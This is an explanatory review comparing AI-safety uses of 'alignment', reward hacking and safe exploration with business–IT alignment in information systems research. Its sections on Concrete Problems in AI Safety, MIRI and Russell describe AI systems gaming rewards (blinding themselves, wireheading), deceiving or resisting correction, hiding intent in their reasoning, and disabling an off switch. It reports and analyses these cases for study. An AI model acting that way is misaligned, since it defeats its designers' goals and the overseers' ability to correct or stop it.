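# How alignment concepts changed meaning in business and information systems research

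## What reward hacking, safe exploration and value alignment mean in AI research

Reward hacking means that an AI system scores higher on the measure its designers gave it in ways that don't serve, or that harm, the goal they had in mind. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error while keeping harm within a limit, both during and after learning. Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what people value, including values they cannot fully state.

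Researchers in three business fields now use these ideas too. Information systems (IS) research studies how organisations build, manage and use computer systems. Management research studies how organisations set goals, divide up work and reward people for it, and e-business research studies buying, selling and advertising online. Some scholars borrowed the terms from computer science, some gave the ideas new names, and some arrived at similar ideas independently. To judge how the concepts changed, one needs to know what they originally meant. This is fairly clear for reward hacking and safe exploration, but not for alignment, because machine learning researchers had already begun to broaden its meaning by the time business scholars adopted the word.

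### Learning from a reward

Reward hacking and safe exploration are both concepts from reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward doesn't indicate which action would have been correct. Over many rounds, the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward.

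Video games provide a simple example of this set-up. DQN, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play Atari games using only the screen image and the goal of raising the score. It started with no knowledge of aliens, bullets, or even left and right. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, used DQN to explain reinforcement learning in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

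DQN's designers wanted a program that plays well, and they used the game's score as a stand-in for that goal. What people want from a system is the objective, the measurable stand-in is the proxy, and a gap between them is a misspecification. In most games the gap does no harm. But *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that if the program finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that the programmers care about. The paper concluded, contrary to ordinary engineering sense, that a more capable learner may be less likely to win the game in the way its makers intended, because it is better at finding loopholes.

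### The five problems of 2016

Much of the vocabulary goes back to a single paper. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to move the discussion of AI risk away from superintelligent machines and towards faults that machine learning researchers could study at once. The authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

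- **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** The designers reward the robot for an office free of messes. It switches off its own vision so that it finds none, or covers the mess with something it cannot see through.
- **Scalable oversight.** People cannot check every decision. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, and it can only occasionally ask whether anyone has lost something.
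- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Robustness to distributional shift.** Strategies that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues sorted the five problems by where the design process goes wrong. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer wrote down the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically consult it often. With safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective may be correct, but the system causes harm by acting on too little knowledge. This sorting is the most useful part of the paper for anyone following the terms into another field, because each kind of fault needs a different fix. *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), Google Research's announcement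 of the paper, called the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

#### Reward hacking

In the 2016 account, reward hacking occurs when an objective has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". A loophole in the reward is part of the environment in which the agent learns, so exploiting it is as good a strategy as any other and not a malfunction. The textbook section *Social Impact* puts the same idea in terms of intention, using the example of a mail-delivery robot that could leave no mail undelivered by putting it all in the garbage.

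Amodei and colleagues gave six reasons why loopholes are so common, including the following four. An agent often sees only part of its world, so designers might base a cleaning robot's reward on the messes it sees, even though they care about all the messes that exist. Large systems contain more exploitable faults than small ones. A reward that depends on an abstract concept usually needs a learned model to recognise that concept, and odd inputs can fool the model. A physical device must compute the reward, and an agent with enough access could tamper with it, which researchers call wireheading.

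The two remaining causes are the closest to business. Suppose a designer notices that a robot which cleans well also uses a lot of bleach, and decides to reward bleach consumption. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. Bleach use did correlate with cleanliness, but only until it was optimised for. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. The last cause is a feedback loop, and its example came from online commerce. A system that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still. An advertisement that got a brief burst of clicks can end up permanently dominant, and nobody can tell from the clicks which advertisements are useful any more.

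Amodei and colleagues argued that if the same few causes produce bad objectives in robots, games and advertising, those causes deserve study in their own right and should not be put down to designers' incompetence alone. They suggested that designers could combine several rewards, since one trick is less likely to satisfy all of them. Designers could also cap the reward, although a cap would not stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. A second agent could search for situations that the reward function scores high but a person would score low. Another option was to plant a deliberate weakness as a trip wire and stop the system if it exploits that weakness. Amodei and colleagues offered these as preliminary ideas, without experiments to back them. Other researchers later gave reward hacking a formal definition.

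#### Safe exploration

An agent that only repeats what has worked will never find anything better, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. Some common methods choose an action at random now and then, and others treat every untried action as promising, but neither approach accounts for danger. In an Atari game the worst outcome is losing a life or some points, but a robot helicopter that explores this way may fly into the ground.

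Engineers often get round the problem by writing the dangers in by hand. They can program the helicopter to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground, whatever its learned behaviour would have it do. This works as long as the dangers are few and the engineers know all of them beforehand. For an agent that runs a power grid, Amodei and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could draw up the full list. They reviewed several more general methods:

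- training the agent to avoid the worst case, or large swings in results, as well as to raise the average;
- starting from demonstrations by experts, so that less exploration is necessary;
- exploring in a simulator;
- letting the agent roam only where it, or a trusted back-up program, can still recover from any mistake;
- asking a person before a risky step, which fails if the steps are too many or too fast.

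The research was not new in 2016. The authors called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes safe exploration as exploration without bad consequences that "outweigh the long-term value of exploration". Read literally, this weighs harm against learning, so a large enough gain could justify a serious loss. Several of the methods the paper reviews instead set a limit in advance, for instance by keeping the probability of a disastrous outcome below some small value, and forbid the agent to cross it however much it might learn. Researchers who write safe exploration as a formula usually use this second form, maximisation under a constraint. A company that experiments on its customers would face quite different rules under the two readings.

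### Where the word "alignment" came from

Value alignment is not one of the five problems. It has a separate history, and a more tangled one.

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, trace concern about value alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He wrote in 1960 that people who start a machine whose actions are fast and irrevocable should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Russell named the value alignment problem in 2014, when he called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values."

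Russell's reasoning is especially relevant to business researchers because he criticised a habit that AI shares with their parent disciplines. In an essay for Edge, he wrote that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in taking the utility function, a formal statement of what to maximise, as given. Someone outside the system supplies the function, and researchers look for better ways to maximise it. When the results are bad, they blame the function rather than the system. Russell objected that a machine that excels at maximising will still make stupid decisions if its utility function leaves out most of what people care about. He gave Quanta Magazine the example of a domestic robot that cooks the cat because the children are hungry and the fridge is empty.

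Russell's remedy was to have the machine learn the objective. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes how someone behaves and infers what objective that behaviour would maximise. For example, a robot that sees its owner get up and grind coffee every morning should infer that its owner wants coffee at that hour. Russell did not expect this to be easy, because he wrote that people are inconsistent and weak-willed and do not all value the same things. He later condensed his approach into three principles.

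In the same months, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, adopted the word for a narrower purpose. Its agenda, announced on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), contains one of the first explicit definitions. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They were concerned that, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, a sufficiently capable system would by default have reason to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it.

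By 2016, when Taylor and colleagues wrote about obstacles to "AI alignment", using the term for a whole problem, MIRI's wording had changed. An aligned system was now one whose behaviour fits "the interests of the operators". The change matters because what an operator wants can differ from what is beneficial, and often will when the operator is a company.

It is unclear who coined the term "AI alignment". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, traces it from Russell's 2014 essay to MIRI and then to the researcher Paul Christiano, and dates its wide use to 2018, when a newsletter and a specialist forum adopted it in their names. But in another thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a contributor reports asking Russell, who said he had not coined it. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log,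 noted that sociologists had long used "alignment" for bringing conduct into line with cultural norms, but found no sign that AI researchers took the term from them.

*User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) is a stronger candidate for a forerunner. It used the phrase twelve years before Russell and treated value alignment as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when their interests differ from yours and you cannot fully observe them. The principal was a user, and the agent was a technological artefact with a limited range of perceptions and actions. Shapiro and Schachter set out conditions under which the user could trust the artefact and proved that it is always possible to create them. A Daniel Shapiro who is apparently the same person holds a doctorate in management science and engineering (SERC, *Daniel Shapiro*). Few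 researchers noticed the paper, and nobody has shown that Russell took the phrase from it. Still, value alignment is not an idea wholly foreign to management. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a philosophical treatment, also bases its definition on the principal–agent framework, which it takes from economics.

None of these writers settled what a "value" is. Duck of Minerva's *the value alignment problems problem* (2017), a post on an international relations blog, reported that AI researchers, when pressed, tended to answer "the user's values", which a political scientist or economist would call preferences. In *Value Alignment*, from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Hu (2026) defines the problem as designing AI agents that do what we really want, and shows that this can mean what we intend, what we prefer, or what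 would be in our best interest. A fourth reading is that the agent should do what is morally right, which brings in people other than the user. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observed that most technical work had assumed one person and one agent, and left aside how to align a system with a society. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which analysed 94 alignment papers, concludes that the field has still barely examined what human values are and whose should count.

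### How machine learning researchers widened the term

The vagueness of the term "alignment" mattered more as the field grew. Shen and colleagues cite a count in which the number of papers rose from fewer than 20 a year to more than 400, with rapid growth by 2017. They found no agreement on key concepts, and authors used "alignment", "AI alignment" and "value alignment" interchangeably. Shen and colleagues considered Christiano's well-known definition, that a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, too general because it fits almost every AI model. Their own definition requires outputs in line with human values, so alignment depends on what a system produces rather than on what it is trying to do.

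Language models made that move attractive. Such a model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and a good prediction need not be true, polite or useful to the person asking. In 2022 OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT, a language model it trained with human feedback to follow instructions. OpenAI wrote that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text or, in other words, that "these models are not aligned with their users". Misalignment, which in MIRI's agenda had meant a superhuman system pursuing the wrong goals, now also covered a chatbot giving a useless answer.

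The InstructGPT paper was a turning point more for its reach than for its originality. Russell had already said in 2014 that even relatively unintelligent systems would need value alignment, and domestic robots were among his standard examples. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found that the idea of superintelligence had strongly influenced the research but was not representative of it. After 2022, "alignment" came to mean something companies do to a product before they release it. A manager or an IS scholar can use the term in this sense without any view on the future of machine intelligence.

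### Three concepts under one name

In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) give the clearest account of the result. They point out that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word should say what is being aligned and to what. They find three common answers to those two questions.

On the concept they call **task reliability**, a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Alignment here applies to locally measurable behaviour, and the standard is the developer's intention. InstructGPT is an example of work on this concept. **Social judiciousness** extends alignment from the model to its use in society. On this view, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends, whether because its training data were biased or because powerful people use it for bad ends. The standard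 comes from outside the company. **Takeover avoidance**, the concern of MIRI's agenda, means aligning whatever a highly capable future system optimises for, so that the system does not work against human interests or escape human control.

Jha and colleagues also argue that work towards one of these ideals can set back another. In their first example, a recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished succeeds at task reliability but fails at social judiciousness if it leaves users addicted or polarised. Their second example is the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. Someone worried about misinformation will want to reduce it, but someone worried about takeover may object that this makes models more competent, and so more dangerous unless specific countermeasures come with it. The third example concerns the reasoning that a model writes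 out before it answers. Developers can train a model until that reasoning contains nothing objectionable, but the training may leave the bad behaviour in place and lead the model to hide its intent.

A difference in what people inspect underlies these cases. It is fairly easy to check whether a system performs a given task, but nobody can list everything it should not do. In formal logic, "everything the system does is something we want" and "it does nothing that we do not want" are equivalent. Jha and colleagues note that in practice developers check the first over a short list of tasks, and that social judiciousness and takeover avoidance largely concern behavior that is not on the list.

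The recommender case is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't depend on forecasts about future machines, only on the observation that a company's wishes and the public good can differ. The case about falsehoods is weaker. It assumes that a more competent model is more dangerous, which would count against nearly any improvement, and the paper offers no measurements. The paper itself leaves open how far reducing falsehoods increases the abilities that would help a model to scheme. It also accepts that some work, such as filtering training data, serves several ideals at once. But it claims only that the ideals conflict in some cases, and the recommender case is enough to support that claim.

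The confusion also matters for auditing. Jha and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but that its provisions on auditing do not separate the three ideals. An auditor could therefore test a model for demographic bias when the concern was that it might copy itself, or the other way round.

### Is alignment a new subject at all?

Jha and colleagues want researchers to qualify the word "alignment", but Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, suggests that they may not need it. HCC is human-centred computing, an established field that includes the study of how people interact with computers. Gilbert has little patience for the superintelligence theorists and sets aside their version of alignment to focus on what he calls the more sensible kind, the attempt to make AI systems respect human intentions and values. He argues that its goal is to make a complex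 technology do what people want, which "is literally what HCC is".

Gilbert bases his argument on more than forty years of work in human-centred computing. Researchers in the field have asked which people a technology is for, how to find out what those people want, how stable their wishes are, whether they can take part in the design, and whether the result is good for them. In Gilbert's view, alignment researchers who ignore this work are reinventing it under new names. He ends by restating the argument as an equation, in a parody of machine learning papers. In the equation, AI systems that minimise some measure of mismatch, summed over everything people want, are a subset of human-centred computing.

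Gilbert is right about a good deal. Designers have decades of experience with the questions that Hu's students and the 94 papers leave open, namely whose values to align with and how anyone would know. His argument is strongest against task reliability and social judiciousness. It does not address takeover avoidance, which he excludes at the start, so on that point it barely overlaps with the work of Jha and colleagues.

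Gilbert mentions learning reward functions as one of the technical problems within alignment, but he does not discuss how a reward that looked right can fail when a powerful optimiser pursues it as an imperfect measure of what people want. This problem is separate from finding out what people want. The designers of the bleach-pouring robot knew they wanted a clean office, and interviews would not have helped them unless they led them to drop the measure. This kind of failure is the hardest part of the AI vocabulary to translate into a general concern for users.

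### Four questions for comparing uses

A scholar in IS, management or e-business who writes about "alignment" or "reward hacking" may therefore be using any of several meanings. Four questions help tell these meanings apart. The first two come from Jha and colleagues, and the other two follow from how Amodei and colleagues sorted their five problems.

1. **What is being aligned?** It may be the goal of a future superhuman system, the outputs of a chatbot, a product together with the people who use it, or a whole organisation.
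2. **To what?** Developers' intentions, users' preferences, the interests of the company that pays for the system and the good of society are different standards, and a system can meet one while it fails another.
3. **How does the failure arise?** The designers may have chosen a bad proxy, or the system may still be learning. It may also be doing exactly what its owner wants, to someone else's cost.
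4. **What remedy follows?** An author can keep a term and change its remedy, and this is often the quickest way to see that the meaning has changed. A better measure of cleanliness would stop the robot from pouring away the bleach. It would do nothing to keep the wet mop out of the socket.

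## The older meaning of alignment in information systems research

Information systems (IS) researchers used the word "alignment" for decades before it was used in AI safety. They meant the fit between a company's strategy and its information technology (IT), usually called business–IT alignment. *Information Systems Alignment* (Benbya, Leidner and Preston, 2019) traces the topic in *MIS Quarterly*, a leading journal of the discipline, to the early and mid-1980s, when surveys already showed that IS executives considered it one of their most important problems. An IS scholar who comes across the phrase "AI alignment" therefore already knows a meaning of "alignment" that does not apply there.

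### The strategic alignment model

Much of this research starts from a model that Henderson and Venkatraman developed at MIT's Sloan School of Management with funding from IBM. They set it out in a working paper, *Strategic Alignment* (1990), and the version they published in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1993 became the standard reference. They objected to the habit of treating IT as back-office support, to be planned once the business strategy was complete. They thought technology could also give a company new strategies to choose from.

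The model divides a company's choices into four domains. Two concern its position in outside markets, and two concern its internal arrangements.

| | Business | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| **External** | *Business strategy:* what the company sells, what it does better than competitors, which alliances it enters | *IT strategy:* which technologies it draws on, what its systems must be especially good at, how it obtains them |
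| **Internal** | *Organisational infrastructure and processes:* reporting lines, workflows, skills | *IT infrastructure and processes:* applications and data, development and maintenance work, skills of the IT staff |

Strategic fit is the match between the external and internal domains, and runs down each column. Functional integration is the match between business and IT, and runs across each row. Henderson and Venkatraman took the unusual step of giving IT an external side. When Kodak handed its data centres to IBM, it made a choice in the technology market, which they count as IT strategy. Whether Kodak's business units should each develop their own systems was an internal matter.

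American Express shows how the domains connect. Its travel division's business strategy was to compete on quick approval of purchases and on sending cardholders copies of their receipts. Approval was slow because a charge card has no preset spending limit, and a customer who had to wait might switch to a rival's credit card. The division therefore needed an expert system, a program that imitates the judgement of experienced staff. Storing and posting paper slips had become too expensive, so it also needed scanners, electronic storage and laser printers. These were decisions about IT strategy. Finally, the IS department had to change to build and maintain the new systems, which was a change in the IT infrastructure domain.

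This route covers three of the four domains and takes the rest of the organisation as given. Henderson and Venkatraman thought that full alignment needs all four, and that managers should also question whichever domain they started from. Even attention to all four may not be enough. One company in their fieldwork first asked how technology could change its business strategy, and then how to carry out that strategy through its organisation and systems. It examined the link between business strategy and organisation twice, but never asked whether its IT department could deliver the IT strategy. The project failed, largely because the company had trouble moving from one generation of systems to the next.

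Henderson and Venkatraman derived six propositions about which planning processes work best, but had not yet tested them and declined to offer the model as a prescription. Their warning that alignment is like "shooting at a moving target" became important later.

### A word with many meanings

Benbya and colleagues reviewed everything *MIS Quarterly* had published on alignment up to July 2023. Searching for "alignment" alone would have missed articles that used fit, linkage, congruence, harmony or gestalt instead. Their search found 67 articles, and they kept 34 after removing those that used such terms only loosely. Twenty-seven of the 34 studied whole organisations.

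Their own definition is broad. Alignment is a process of "continual adjustments between business and IS" that may improve an organisation's performance. They sort the research into three dimensions:

- **Strategic alignment**, the most studied, concerns the match between IS strategy and business strategy.
- **Operational alignment** concerns the match between systems and business processes.
- **Social alignment** concerns values, communication and shared understanding among business and IT executives.

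The effect of alignment on performance is less clear. Benbya and colleagues report a 2014 meta-analysis that found alignment was positively related to performance overall, but that strategic alignment was negatively related to firm performance in some situations. They suggest that a company may focus so much on planning that it neglects results, or may align its top managers but neglect its middle managers. The studies of social alignment in the journal had not examined its effect on performance.

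### How researchers measure it

Some of the inconsistency may come from the measures. Tallon, Queiroz and colleagues (2016), in *Business Process and Information Technology Alignment*, describe three common methods and find fault with each. Matching is only a yes-or-no test of whether business strategy and IT strategy have the same focus. Moderation multiplies a score for one by a score for the other, so a firm scoring 2 and 6 gets the same result, 12, as a firm scoring 6 and 2 or 3 and 4. Profile deviation sets an ideal pattern of IT use for each strategy and measures how far a firm departs from it. The choice of method can decide the result. One earlier study in their review found no effect on performance with matching but a positive link with moderation.

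Tallon and colleagues worked with profile deviation, which measures a firm's distance from an ideal profile. Researchers usually take the absolute or squared distance, which is a flaw because a firm with too much IT then counts as just as misaligned as a firm with too little. Tallon and colleagues call the excess "IT slack" and the deficit "IT shortfall". They argue that slack can be a sensible choice because spare capacity lets a firm respond quickly when its market changes.

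To separate the two, they surveyed executives at 317 American and European firms. In each firm a planner divided 100 points among three strategies: operational excellence, customer intimacy and product leadership. An IT executive rated how heavily the firm used IT in five business processes. A panel of nine judges had decided whether each strategy called for above-average (+1), average (0) or below-average (−1) use of IT in each process. For supplier relations their ratings were +1, −1 and 0. A firm that splits its points 60–20–20 therefore has an ideal score of

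0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4

Suppose a firm needs a level of IT use of 0.4, standardised against its industry, but its actual use is 0.1. It has a shortfall of 0.3. A similar firm with actual use of 0.7 has a slack of 0.3. The usual method subtracts the size of the gap from 1, so both firms score 0.7. Tallon and colleagues keep the sign of the gap, so the first firm scores 0.7 and the second 1.3.

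At the firm level, the usual measure had almost no correlation with the value that executives thought they got from IT (−0.02), while the signed measure had a strong one (0.63). In the processes most critical to a firm's strategy, shortfall was associated with lower value (−0.44) and slack with higher value (0.50). 77 per cent of firms had slack in at least one process.

The strong correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Slack raises the score without limit, so heavier use of IT always improves the score, and the measure is hardly one of fit. The correlation may mainly reflect that firms which use a lot of IT also report getting a lot from it. Different executives supplied the two ratings, which reduces bias but does not rule out this explanation. Tallon and colleagues concede that successful firms may simply be able to afford more slack.

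Their prediction that slack would gather in critical processes also failed, as they found much more of it elsewhere. The journal's editor suggested that this happens when a firm spreads its IT budget evenly, leaving too little where the need is high and too much where it is low.

Their objection to the old measure still holds because it follows from the arithmetic. A chief information officer who trusted the measure could conclude that a well-equipped firm was misaligned and buy even more equipment.

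### Is there anything to measure?

Claudio Ciborra, an IS scholar at the University of Bologna, thought that a better formula would not help. *De profundis?* (Ciborra, 1997), a critique named after the opening words of a psalm for the dead, recounts the history of the strategic alignment model as the rise and fall of a fashion. At a meeting in California in 1994, academics and consultants worried that they could not tell whether a firm was aligned. A manager at IBM's consulting arm voiced doubts in 1995, and the corporate funding stopped soon after. By 1996, researchers who had called alignment a key challenge had won a prize for a paper that covered much the same subject without using the term.

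Ciborra wrote that there is "no pure alignment to be measured out there". He argued that managers improvise and muddle through, and that people use technology in ways nobody planned, which he called drift. In his account, researchers tidied up the improvising and called it strategy, assumed that technology was under control and called it IT, and then found that they could not measure the strength of the link they had drawn between the two.

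He wanted researchers to watch what people do when a new system arrives, and he proposed three words to describe it. *Care* is the long, unglamorous work of fitting the system into daily routines. *Hospitality* is accepting the system as one would a stranger. It can turn into hostility, as when staff feared that software for sharing knowledge would let management watch them. *Cultivation* is letting technology build up beyond present needs. Toyota, for example, invested in flexible production to handle small runs for a small market, and those investments later helped it compete internationally.

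Ciborra's account of how managers spend their days is persuasive, but alignment can still be a useful abstraction for managers whose work doesn't follow it neatly. He conceded at the end that it might be too early to abandon the concept, and the term has remained in use since his death. *The Operationalization of Strategic Alignment* (Riedinger, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), for example, sets out a four-step procedure for getting business and IT staff to discuss strategy with each other.

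IS researchers incorporated much of the criticism into the concept of alignment. If alignment is continual adjustment, as Benbya and colleagues define it, then improvisation is part of it. They also conclude that periods of misalignment are beneficial because of the adjustments that follow. Tallon's slack likewise resembles Toyota's spare capability, although Ciborra would have disliked the correlations. *IT alignment*, a review of the literature, records a further objection, that IT should often challenge the business rather than follow it. Many IS researchers now accept this too, and treat IT and business strategy as developing together. These changes have made the concept vaguer, because if misalignment can be good for a firm and alignment never reaches an end state, it is hard to say which firms are failing to align.

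### The two senses compared

The four questions for comparing uses of "alignment" bring out how little the two senses share.

| | Business–IT alignment | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **What is aligned** | An IT department, its systems and its plans | The goals or behaviour of an AI system |
| **To what** | The company's strategy | The intentions, preferences or values of developers, users or society |
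| **How failure arises** | Separate planning, a change of strategy, too few resources | A system optimises a faulty proxy, or acts on too little knowledge |
| **Remedy** | Joint planning, investment, conversation between executives | Better objectives, human feedback, oversight, limits on behaviour |

The biggest difference is in how failure arises. A payroll system may stop suiting the company, but it does not search for ways to look suitable. The closest case to misspecification in the older literature is the officer who buys equipment because of a bad measure, but that officer is mistaken about the firm, not exploiting a loophole. If the company tied the officer's bonus to the signed score, which anyone can raise by buying more IT, the officer would have a reason to game it. The fault would then lie in the incentive, and the strategic alignment model does not cover incentives.

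The targets also differ. Business–IT alignment means fitting IT to the company's strategy, or adjusting the two to each other, without considering whether the strategy is good for anyone else. The click-maximising recommender that Jha and colleagues describe could fit a media company's strategy perfectly and so count as aligned in this sense.

### Where the senses run together

Now that AI is an ordinary part of corporate IT, some researchers have extended the older sense of alignment to it. Ikart does this in *Strategic alignment of artificial intelligence capabilities with business strategy and value creation*, whose title makes clear what is being aligned with what. The wording is easier to misread in *Strategic alignment and AI Adoption* (2025), a survey of 233 people about whether AI had made them more productive. Its abstract lists "strategic AI alignment" as a variable alongside organisational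 support and employee autonomy. Without "strategic", the phrase would be identical to the AI researchers' term, and consultants do write of "AI misalignment" when they mean poor strategic fit.

In these cases only the words overlap, but *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts* (2025), which concerns AI assistants that work inside a company, mixes the ideas themselves. Its section on alignment strategies opens with a worry familiar to AI researchers, that a misaligned assistant could erode the firm's control over its decisions. The proposed remedy, that the firm shape the assistant's perspective, also belongs to AI alignment. The section then lists three forms of alignment. In the first, "supportive" alignment, the assistant reinforces the firm's declared mission. The thing aligned is still a language model, but the standard is now very close to corporate strategy.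 The other two forms move away from that standard. An "adversarial" assistant tests the mission for weaknesses, and a "diverse" one points out stakeholders whom the firm has overlooked. But a firm that chose only the supportive form could call its assistant aligned regardless of how the mission affected outsiders.

Distinguishing the two senses of alignment matters in practice because success in one can mean failure in the other. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, notes that a company that buys a commercial AI system to support its decisions also gets the value judgements its vendor built in, and can neither see them clearly nor renegotiate them. Park gave language models business scenarios, some with two options and some that required them to rank the interests of several stakeholders. To isolate the effect of alignment training, Park compared one openly available model before and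 after the training. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances justified it. The training also changed whose interests the model ranked first, rather than making it neutral between stakeholders. A company with different priorities would therefore have a system that was aligned by its vendor's standard but a poor fit with the company's own strategy.

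## How a 2021 review and a 2024 tutorial explained alignment to information systems readers

Two short texts explain the AI researchers' sense of alignment to an IS audience. Han and Nikou's *Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment Principles*, from the 2021 Bled eConference, reviews what IS journals had published on AI and human values. Boncella's *AI and management* (2024), from the journal *Issues in Information Systems*, is a tutorial on AI in managers' decisions. Both correctly explain that alignment aims to make AI systems act in line with human values. They explain much less well how a system comes to miss that aim, and therefore how to correct it. Because it is uncertain how often other researchers have cited these texts, they are better evidence of what IS readers could find on the subject than of what the discipline came to believe.

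### What the 2021 search could find

Han and Nikou asked whether IS research had helped explain how to align AI with human values. They searched Web of Science, Google Scholar and two other databases, along with eight leading IS journals and five journals on AI within the discipline. They had already used this set of journals in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence Alignment with Human Values* (Han, Kelly and colleagues, 2020). They included original studies in English from 2000 to 2020.

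The search returned 327 articles. Han and Nikou removed 302, some of them duplicates, and read the other 25 in full. They reported that none of the 25 took the same approach to AI and human values as their own. They concluded that IS research had contributed too little to understanding either human values or alignment, and that most of its work on AI was technical or managerial.

This search is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may well be true. The listed search terms combine "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "human value*", where the asterisk allows any ending. An article about users' preferences, badly chosen performance measures or the delegation of decisions to software would turn up only if it also mentioned human values. Benbya and colleagues avoided this problem in their review of the older kind of alignment by also searching for synonyms.

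Han and Nikou also left out articles mainly about ethics, which was not their focus, and this exclusion matters even more. An IS scholar who asked what AI systems ought to value would probably have called the question ethical, so the review found little discussion of its subject after excluding the articles most likely to discuss it. Its standard of relevance was also strict, since an article could say a good deal about AI and values without resembling the reviewers' own approach.

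Some of the articles they summarise come close to the subject. By their account, Aleksander warned in the *Journal of Information Technology* in 2017 that AI could seriously threaten humanity if its algorithms followed no broader values than "pragmatic efficiency". This resembles Russell's complaint about utility functions that leave out most of what people care about. In a 2003 article on software that schedules meetings, Glezer raised the problem that such agents interfere with people's ability to decide how much control to keep. Other articles are much further from the subject, including one on detecting credit card fraud and one on classifying patents. Han and Nikou did not list all 25 articles, for lack of space, so readers cannot check how they sorted them.

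The 2021 review supports only the conclusion that, outside ethics, few articles in the leading IS journals before 2021 used the words "AI" and "human values" together and made the connection between them their main subject.

### Russell's three principles in two versions

Han and Nikou take their account of alignment from the three principles in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell repeats the principles in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and the two versions differ most in the last row.

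| | Russell | Han and Nikou |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." | *Altruism:* the AI's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible. |
| **2** | The machine is "initially uncertain" about what those preferences are. | *Humility:* the AI is not certain at first what human values are, but may learn them by observing people. |
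| **3** | "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." | People must learn to be better, or perhaps simpler. |

Han and Nikou cite Russell's book, but their wording is closer to his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, in which he spoke of "a principle of altruism" and "a law of humility". His third principle, in the talk as in the book, was that a machine learns what people want mainly by observing their choices. He ended the talk by hoping that "we will learn to be better people", and Han and Nikou seem to have turned this remark into a principle.

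Their version keeps learning from behaviour but moves it into the humility principle, as something an AI "may" do with the help of advanced machine learning. Russell's proposal depends on this learning, so it cannot be optional.

### Why the machine has to observe people

Russell uses the term "standard model" for building machines that pursue a fixed objective. He formalises his alternative as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act together. The robot's only job is to provide what the person wants, which the person knows but the robot does not. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, and revises those probabilities as the person acts. The person may also act differently because the robot is there, for example by trying to teach it.

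In the talk, Russell illustrated the benefit of this by imagining a robot with the fixed objective of fetching coffee. It has a reason to disable its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that is unsure of its objective has a reason to leave the switch alone, because it can expect its owner to switch it off only when it is doing something wrong, which it wants to avoid.

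Some invented numbers make the reasoning clearer. Suppose a robot is about to do something that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of costing the owner 10. The owner knows which it is. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it leaves the switch alone, the owner will stop it whenever the action is harmful, and the expected value is

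0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore gains its owner 4 more points by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the action was good, leaving the switch alone would gain nothing. Russell reports that, in general, an uncertain robot's incentive to let people switch it off is never negative.

Without the principle about human behaviour, the robot is as uncertain as before, but it no longer treats the owner's hand on the switch as evidence. It can only go by the average, which is 2, and it would lose those 2 points if the owner switched it off, so it now has a reason to disable the switch. Russell makes the general point in his chapter that uncertainty averages out when no further evidence can reduce it, leaving a machine with a definite objective. The machine's uncertainty protects people only if information about their preferences keeps reaching it while it runs.

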